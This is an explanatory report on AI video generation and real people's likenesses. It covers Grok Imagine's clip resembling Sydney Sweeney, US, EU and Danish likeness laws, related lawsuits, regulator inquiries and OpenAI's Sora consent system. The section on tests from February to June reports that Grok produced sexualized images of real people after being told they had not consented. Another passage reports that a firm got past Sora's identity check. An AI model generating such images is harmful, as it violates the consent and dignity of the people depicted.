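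That answer is least convincing when the user didn't ask for the actor's face. If Patrascu's prompt described only a woman in a spaceship, xAI's model supplied every feature that makes the clip a likeness of Sweeney, which strengthens his legal position and weakens xAI's. If he uploaded a photograph of her, the opposite is true.

### Newer laws on AI likenesses

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. "Intimate" essentially means showing nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so a clip of a clothed woman asking about video length falls well outside the definition, even with a suggestive glance. In January 2026, X would not yet have had to meet the 48-hour deadline even for a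 nude video, because Congress had given platforms a year to prepare.

Other lawmakers have tried to cover ordinary likenesses as well:

| Law | Date | Scope | January clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, US | Criminal ban from 19 May 2025, removal duty from 19 May 2026 | Intimate images without consent | Not covered |
| NO FAKES Act, US | Reintroduced in April 2025, with no sign of passage by early December 2026 | Realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance | Would probably be covered |
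| Synthetic performer law, New York | In force from 9 June 2026 | Disclosure of AI-made performers in advertisements | Too early, and probably not covered anyway |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | In force from 1 July 2024 | Unauthorized use of a person's voice or likeness | Possibly covered, given a link to Tennessee |
| Copyright amendment, Denmark | Planned start on 31 March 2026 | Realistic digital imitations of anyone | Too early |

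The NO FAKES Act would change Sweeney's position most. It would give everyone in the United States a right over realistic digital replicas of themselves, whether or not the replicas are used in advertising. It has exceptions for news, documentaries, satire and parody, so Musk could still argue that one of them covers the joke. It would also classify the new right as intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230, which would end the split between the courts for claims under the Act. But a company's liability for an AI tool would depend on whether it designed the tool primarily to make unauthorized replicas, and Grok Imagine has many other uses. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

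New York's law on synthetic performers requires advertisers to clearly disclose any such performer they know is in an advertisement, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. It covers only artificial performers whom viewers would not recognize as a real performer. An advertisement showing an invented woman in a spaceship would therefore need a label, but one showing a recognizable Sweeney would fall under the state's older privacy law, which requires written consent for advertising uses.

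Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act) added voices, including imitations, to a publicity law that already protected names and likenesses. It makes people liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness when they know that person has not authorized it, which could apply to Musk's post. Like the federal bill, it covers software only if the software's primary purpose or function is to produce unauthorized likenesses.

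In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding a similar right to copyright law, which would let people demand the removal of realistic imitations of their appearance or voice, with exceptions for satire and parody. The right would last until 50 years after a person's death. It would apply only in Denmark and was due to take effect two months after Musk's post.

### James, EBY and Lipa

On 17 November 2026 the basketball player LeBron James sued PlayVision, the maker of the betting-research app Bron, and its two founders in federal court in Manhattan. CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app* (2026) reported that he accuses them of deliberately violating his publicity rights and trademarks. According to Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026), the app's advertisement showed an AI figure with James's voice and tattoos,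 wearing a No. 23 jersey marked "Bron" and scrolling through the app in a locker room.

Of the recent disputes, this one most resembles the January clip, though it involves an athlete rather than an actress, and the facts favor James more than Sweeney. PlayVision gave its product his nickname, so it can hardly claim that the resemblance was accidental. The advertisement also harmed him in a specific way, because it showed an active player looking through bets on NBA games, which the league forbids players to make. He also has an exclusive agreement with the prediction market Polymarket, which his lawyers can cite as evidence of a market for the endorsement he says PlayVision took.

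James's lawyers wrote to PlayVision on 5 November, and it removed the advertisement from its own X and Instagram accounts. By then reposts had helped the advertisement reach about a million views, and other people's copies were still online when James sued. Sweeney would face the same problem on a larger scale, because Musk's original video had already had more than 48 million views and an order against him would not remove copies posted by others.

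404 Media's *LeBron James' Lawyers Send Cease-and-Desist to AI Company* reported that James's lawyers also wrote to the creators of software that let people make AI videos of basketball stars, including some of James pregnant. It called the letter one of the first known legal threats by a major celebrity against an AI company over such imagery. The letter is closer to a claim against xAI because it targets the maker of a generator, but it doesn't establish what a court would decide. The two companies' products also differ, since the software's creators offered videos of particular players, while xAI sells a general video generator.

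Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* reports on a suit against the underwear company EBY. A lifestyle content creator who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for EBY alleges that the company used AI to make a deepfake of her and posted a video in which she appeared partly nude. EBY had a contract with her, and the case may depend on what she agreed to in it. Sweeney had no known agreement with xAI, and her work for American Eagle gave no one else permission to use her face. But the EBY suit concerns a partly nude video, so it is a limited guide to a clip in which the actor is clothed.

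In a complaint filed in California on 8 May 2026, the singer Dua Lipa alleges that Samsung printed a photograph of her on cardboard television boxes without permission (*Dua Lipa v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, Lepera, Ismaj and Anfuso, 2026). The case doesn't involve AI, but she sues under section 3344, the common-law right and the Lanham Act, the same three claims that Sweeney could use. She asks for at least $15 million.

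Lipa has two advantages over Sweeney. Stein's *Dua Lipa Sues Samsung for $15M over Use of Her Image* reports that Lipa owns the copyright in the photograph, which she acquired from someone else. Sweeney can't own a copyright in her own face. Lipa's lawyers also have customers' comments, including one from a fan who wrote, "I saw the box so I decided to get it." The comments are good evidence that her picture sold televisions but weaker evidence of false endorsement, since a fan may want a box with Lipa on it without believing that she recommends the television.

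The case could also clarify what "knowing" means. Withers' *No permission, no endorsements*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Samsung is said to have relied on a content supplier's assurance that the rights were clear. Samsung knew its boxes showed a woman, so the dispute may depend on whether it knew that she had not agreed. Lipa says that she complained in June 2025 and that Samsung kept selling the boxes, which makes the supplier's assurance a poor excuse for the later sales.

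In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *Samsung Asks Judge to Toss Dua Lipa's $15 Million Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Samsung had asked the court to dismiss the case. Samsung argues that the photograph appeared in its TV Plus interface as an example of what a customer might see, and did not imply that Lipa endorsed the televisions. xAI could make almost the same argument about the January clip, which also showed customers what the product could display. There is no sign of a ruling yet. If Samsung wins on this point, xAI would have a useful precedent, though a television maker chooses a sample from existing pictures, while xAI's product generated the picture of Sweeney.

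## Grok Imagine and real people's likenesses from February to December 2026

In the ten months after the January clip, xAI made Grok Imagine's videos longer and sharper and limited the tool to paying subscribers. There is no sign that xAI adopted a rule against showing recognizable, fully dressed people without their consent. The restrictions protecting real people concerned nudity and revealing clothes, and journalists kept finding gaps in them.

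### New versions of the tool

Version 1.0 of Grok Imagine, which made ten-second clips at 720p, came out in early February, a few days after Musk's post. Longer clips followed in March, version 1.5 in May and another update in July. By October the tool could make videos at up to 1080p, according to *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). None of these releases is known to have changed the rules on real people's likenesses.

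Two technical changes could have made such rules easier to apply. By May, users could supply reference pictures, which make it easier to put a real actress into a new scene, but xAI could ask whether she has agreed when a user uploads one. Version 1.5 starts from a still picture even when the user supplies only text, so xAI could run a face check on that still before using computing power on the video. The check would miss anyone who entered the scene later, but it would probably have caught a clip like Patrascu's, assuming that the woman was visible from the start. There is no sign that xAI does either.

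### Edited photographs and generated faces

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that, under the restrictions X announced on 14 January, the ban on editing photographs applied everywhere, but Grok would refuse to generate a new picture of a real person in a bikini only in places where such pictures are illegal. The headline of Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) suggested a complete block, but the statement quoted in the article covered only editing.

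This difference matters most for famous people. Making a fake picture of a neighbor requires uploading a photograph, so the stricter rule applies, but an actress's name may be enough to make one of her because the model has probably learned her face. The January rules therefore gave Sweeney less protection than they gave a woman whose face the model had not learned.

Musk's standard was stricter on this point. It allowed R-rated nudity only for imaginary adults, which would rule out real people whether a user uploaded a photograph or typed a name.

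xAI also restricted access. By 19 March only paying subscribers could use Grok Imagine on its website and app, which closed the free route that CBS News had tested in January. A payment record may help to identify someone who abuses the tool, and a price discourages casual users. It doesn't limit what a subscriber can make, however, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in October that subscribers still had the "Spicy" mode.

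### Tests from February to June

Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) describes a test of Grok by nine Reuters reporters after X had announced limits on the chatbot. The reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, and in many cases told Grok that the person shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of the first 55 prompts and, some days later, for 29 of another 43. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could easily be due to chance. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

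The test is better evidence than CBS's, which involved a single reporter. It also shows that Grok wasn't just mistaking real people for imaginary ones, since the reporters had told it that the subjects were real and unwilling.

In April, NBC News reviewed images made with Grok and found that sexualized pictures of real people were still appearing. Two months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found such deepfakes on Grok's own platform. Some of them may predate the January restrictions, so their presence doesn't prove that Grok would still generate them. But xAI has less excuse for hosting them than for generating them, because it can search the pictures already on its servers, while a filter has to predict what a prompt will produce.

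This is consistent with AI Forensics' finding that undressed people made up a much smaller share of what Grok's public account posted by mid-January, because the total could fall a long way and still leave enough images for reporters to find. All three investigations looked for sexualized images, so they don't show how often the tool still returned an actress's face in an ordinary scene.

### Where the inquiries and lawsuits stand

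| Proceeding | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Found in June that Grok's image generation had violated privacy law |
| European Commission, on X | Still investigating in early December |
| Ofcom, on X | Narrowed its case to illegal content on 14 October |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office, on X and xAI | Opened investigations on 3 February |
| Irish Data Protection Commission, on X | Opened an investigation in February |
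| Paris prosecutors, on X | Continued after Musk missed a hearing on 20 April |
| California's attorney general, on xAI | Told xAI to stop on 16 January, with no known outcome |
| Women's proposed class action, California | Judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas |
| Ashley St. Clair's suit, New York | xAI argues that it belongs in Texas |
| Three Tennessee teenagers' suit, California | Filed on 16 March |
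| British MP Jess Asato's suit | Filed on 3 June |

Of the regulators in the table, only Canada's is known to have reached a conclusion about the images. Its finding may also be the most relevant to clips like Musk's, because Canadian privacy law generally requires a company to get someone's consent before using their personal information commercially, and a recognizable face can be personal information whatever the person is wearing. But the commissioner was responding to sexualized images and did not rule on clothed ones. The office also relies on recommendations and agreements, and needs a court to force a company to comply.

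The British and Irish data regulators enforce similarly broad laws. The Irish investigation covers four articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: its basic principles and the requirements to have a legal ground for processing personal data, to design products with privacy in mind, and to assess risky processing in advance. All four also apply to a photograph of a clothed actress. Both regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, so their decisions could affect Grok Imagine more than the Canadian one.

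Ofcom's powers are narrower. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, records that on 3 February Ofcom decided xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left only X. Two weeks later Ofcom announced an audit of X and of Grok on X, in which its researchers would use Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that Ofcom then found that users who had not proved they were adults could access some pornography on X. X fixed this, and in October Ofcom set aside that part of the case to concentrate on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent. It had made no findings against X by then and planned another update before the end of the year.

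The European Commission is also investigating X, but the case had no outcome when Vergnolle (2026) wrote about it on 3 December in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that X had published three of these assessments, none of which mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it in either case, even if X calls it a separate product. That seems right for Grok's public account, which posted its pictures directly into conversations on X.

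### The EU's ban on nudification tools

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a new ban under its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, nobody may sell, deploy or use AI systems in the EU that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. A general tool can stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards. These may include safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

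Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had yet to enforce the existing one. The objection is strong for images on X, but the Commission's investigation of X excludes the standalone Grok app, while the new ban applies to AI systems wherever people use them. The ban also lets regulators act against the company that makes the tool, a power Ofcom lacks under British online safety law.

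The ban protects any "identifiable person", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). If someone's prompt for an unnamed woman produced a nude video with Sweeney's face, the lack of a name would not exclude the video from that wording. It is less clear what xAI would have had to do to prevent such a video, since the Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comments until 8 January 2027. Enforcement may also be uneven at first, since 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for it.

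Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States, the ban would not have covered the January clip itself.

### Paris and the civil suits

French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Prosecutors had first looked into X's algorithms and data extraction, then expanded their investigation to include Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. In March, *Le Monde* reported that they suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. His jokes about bikini pictures could help show that motive, but they are weak evidence on their own because he promotes nearly everything his companies release. Prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing in April. He did not attend, and they said that his absence would not stop the investigation.

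The American rulings so far are procedural. In the proposed class action by women whom Grok users had depicted in sexual situations, xAI wanted the plaintiffs to reveal their names. A federal judge let them remain anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that xAI also failed to have the case paused or sent to Texas. The case can continue in California, but the court has not decided whether xAI is liable for the pictures.

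xAI has made Texas an issue in St. Clair's case too. It sued her there, arguing that she broke the terms of service she had accepted when she took the company to court in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. A company can reasonably expect customers to follow an agreement about where to sue. The argument is much weaker against people who never used Grok and only appear in its pictures. If Sweeney ever sued, xAI might look for an account in her name.

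The Tennessee teenagers say that a Grok user turned pictures of them into sexual abuse images without their knowledge. They want damages and an order stopping Grok from producing such images. An amended complaint that Vergnolle cites alleges that xAI omitted "industry-standard guardrails", which treats the generator as a badly designed product. Suing xAI on this basis has an advantage over suing the user, who may be anonymous or have no money. The same argument would be harder to apply to the January clip, because product liability law deals mostly with injuries, and Sweeney's main loss was control over her likeness and perhaps a fee.

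Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, is suing for misuse of private information over fake sexualized images of herself. English courts have allowed such claims even when the information is false. That helps people shown in fake nudes, but it would do little for an actress shown clothed and discussing a software update.

### OpenAI's consent system for Sora

OpenAI had tried a different approach before Musk posted the January clip. When it launched its Sora video app on 30 September 2025, it said the app would block depictions of living public figures unless they had opted in through a feature called "cameo". Users recorded a short video with sound, which OpenAI used to check their identity and capture their face and voice. They then chose who could put them in videos: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could see any video they appeared in, including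 other people's drafts, and could delete it or withdraw permission.

At launch, Sora also refused to animate uploaded photographs of real people. Under these rules, Patrascu could not have animated a picture of Sweeney or used her name in a prompt unless a filter failed. A prompt that named nobody could still have been accepted, unless OpenAI also checked the finished video.

OpenAI's checks sometimes failed. Videos of the actor Bryan Cranston appeared in the app's first weeks although he had not opted in, and he complained to SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies, and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, reported getting past the identity check within a day of the launch.

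Other problems came from OpenAI's rules themselves. They did not protect dead people, and OpenAI stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. only after his estate objected to disrespectful videos. Some living users who had let anyone use their cameos found strangers putting them in fetish videos, which they had hardly agreed to. OpenAI soon let people add written restrictions on how others could depict them. An actress might likewise agree to appear in a science-fiction scene but not to advertise the software that made it.

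Even with these faults, Sora protected living actors much better than Grok Imagine did. OpenAI treated the unauthorized use of Cranston's likeness as an error to correct, while Musk announced a new version of Grok Imagine with an apparently unauthorized likeness of Sweeney. The comparison can't be continued through 2026 because OpenAI announced in March that it was closing Sora, and the app shut down in April. Press reports attributed the closure mainly to computing costs and OpenAI's other priorities, so it is not evidence that asking for consent had made the app unworkable.

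### The Odyssey film

In July 2026 Musk promised a full-length, "historically accurate" AI version of Homer's *Odyssey* by the end of the year. He had repeatedly attacked Christopher Nolan's film adaptation as too "woke", particularly for casting Lupita Nyong'o, who is Black, as both Helen of Troy and her sister Clytemnestra. The first episode of Musk's version appeared in late October and lasted seven minutes. Dev Walker, a director who specializes in AI, and the production company Wonder Studios made it using Grok Imagine.

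Euronews' *'Pure garbage'* (2026) reported widespread ridicule. Quiroz-Gutierrez described jarring transitions and plastic-looking characters, and quoted a viewer who asked why people in a historically accurate film were speaking English. Some users, however, saw it as a good step forward for AI video.

The complaints in these reports were about quality and accuracy, and there is no sign that viewers recognized a real actor in the cast. The film's makers also had more control over any resemblance to real actors than someone posting a single clip. A seven-minute film takes at least 28 fifteen-second clips, and a character has to look the same in all of them. Filmmakers who work with AI usually do this by supplying the same reference pictures each time. If Walker's team did so, it chose the characters' faces before generating the scenes and could have replaced any that looked too much like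 a known actor.
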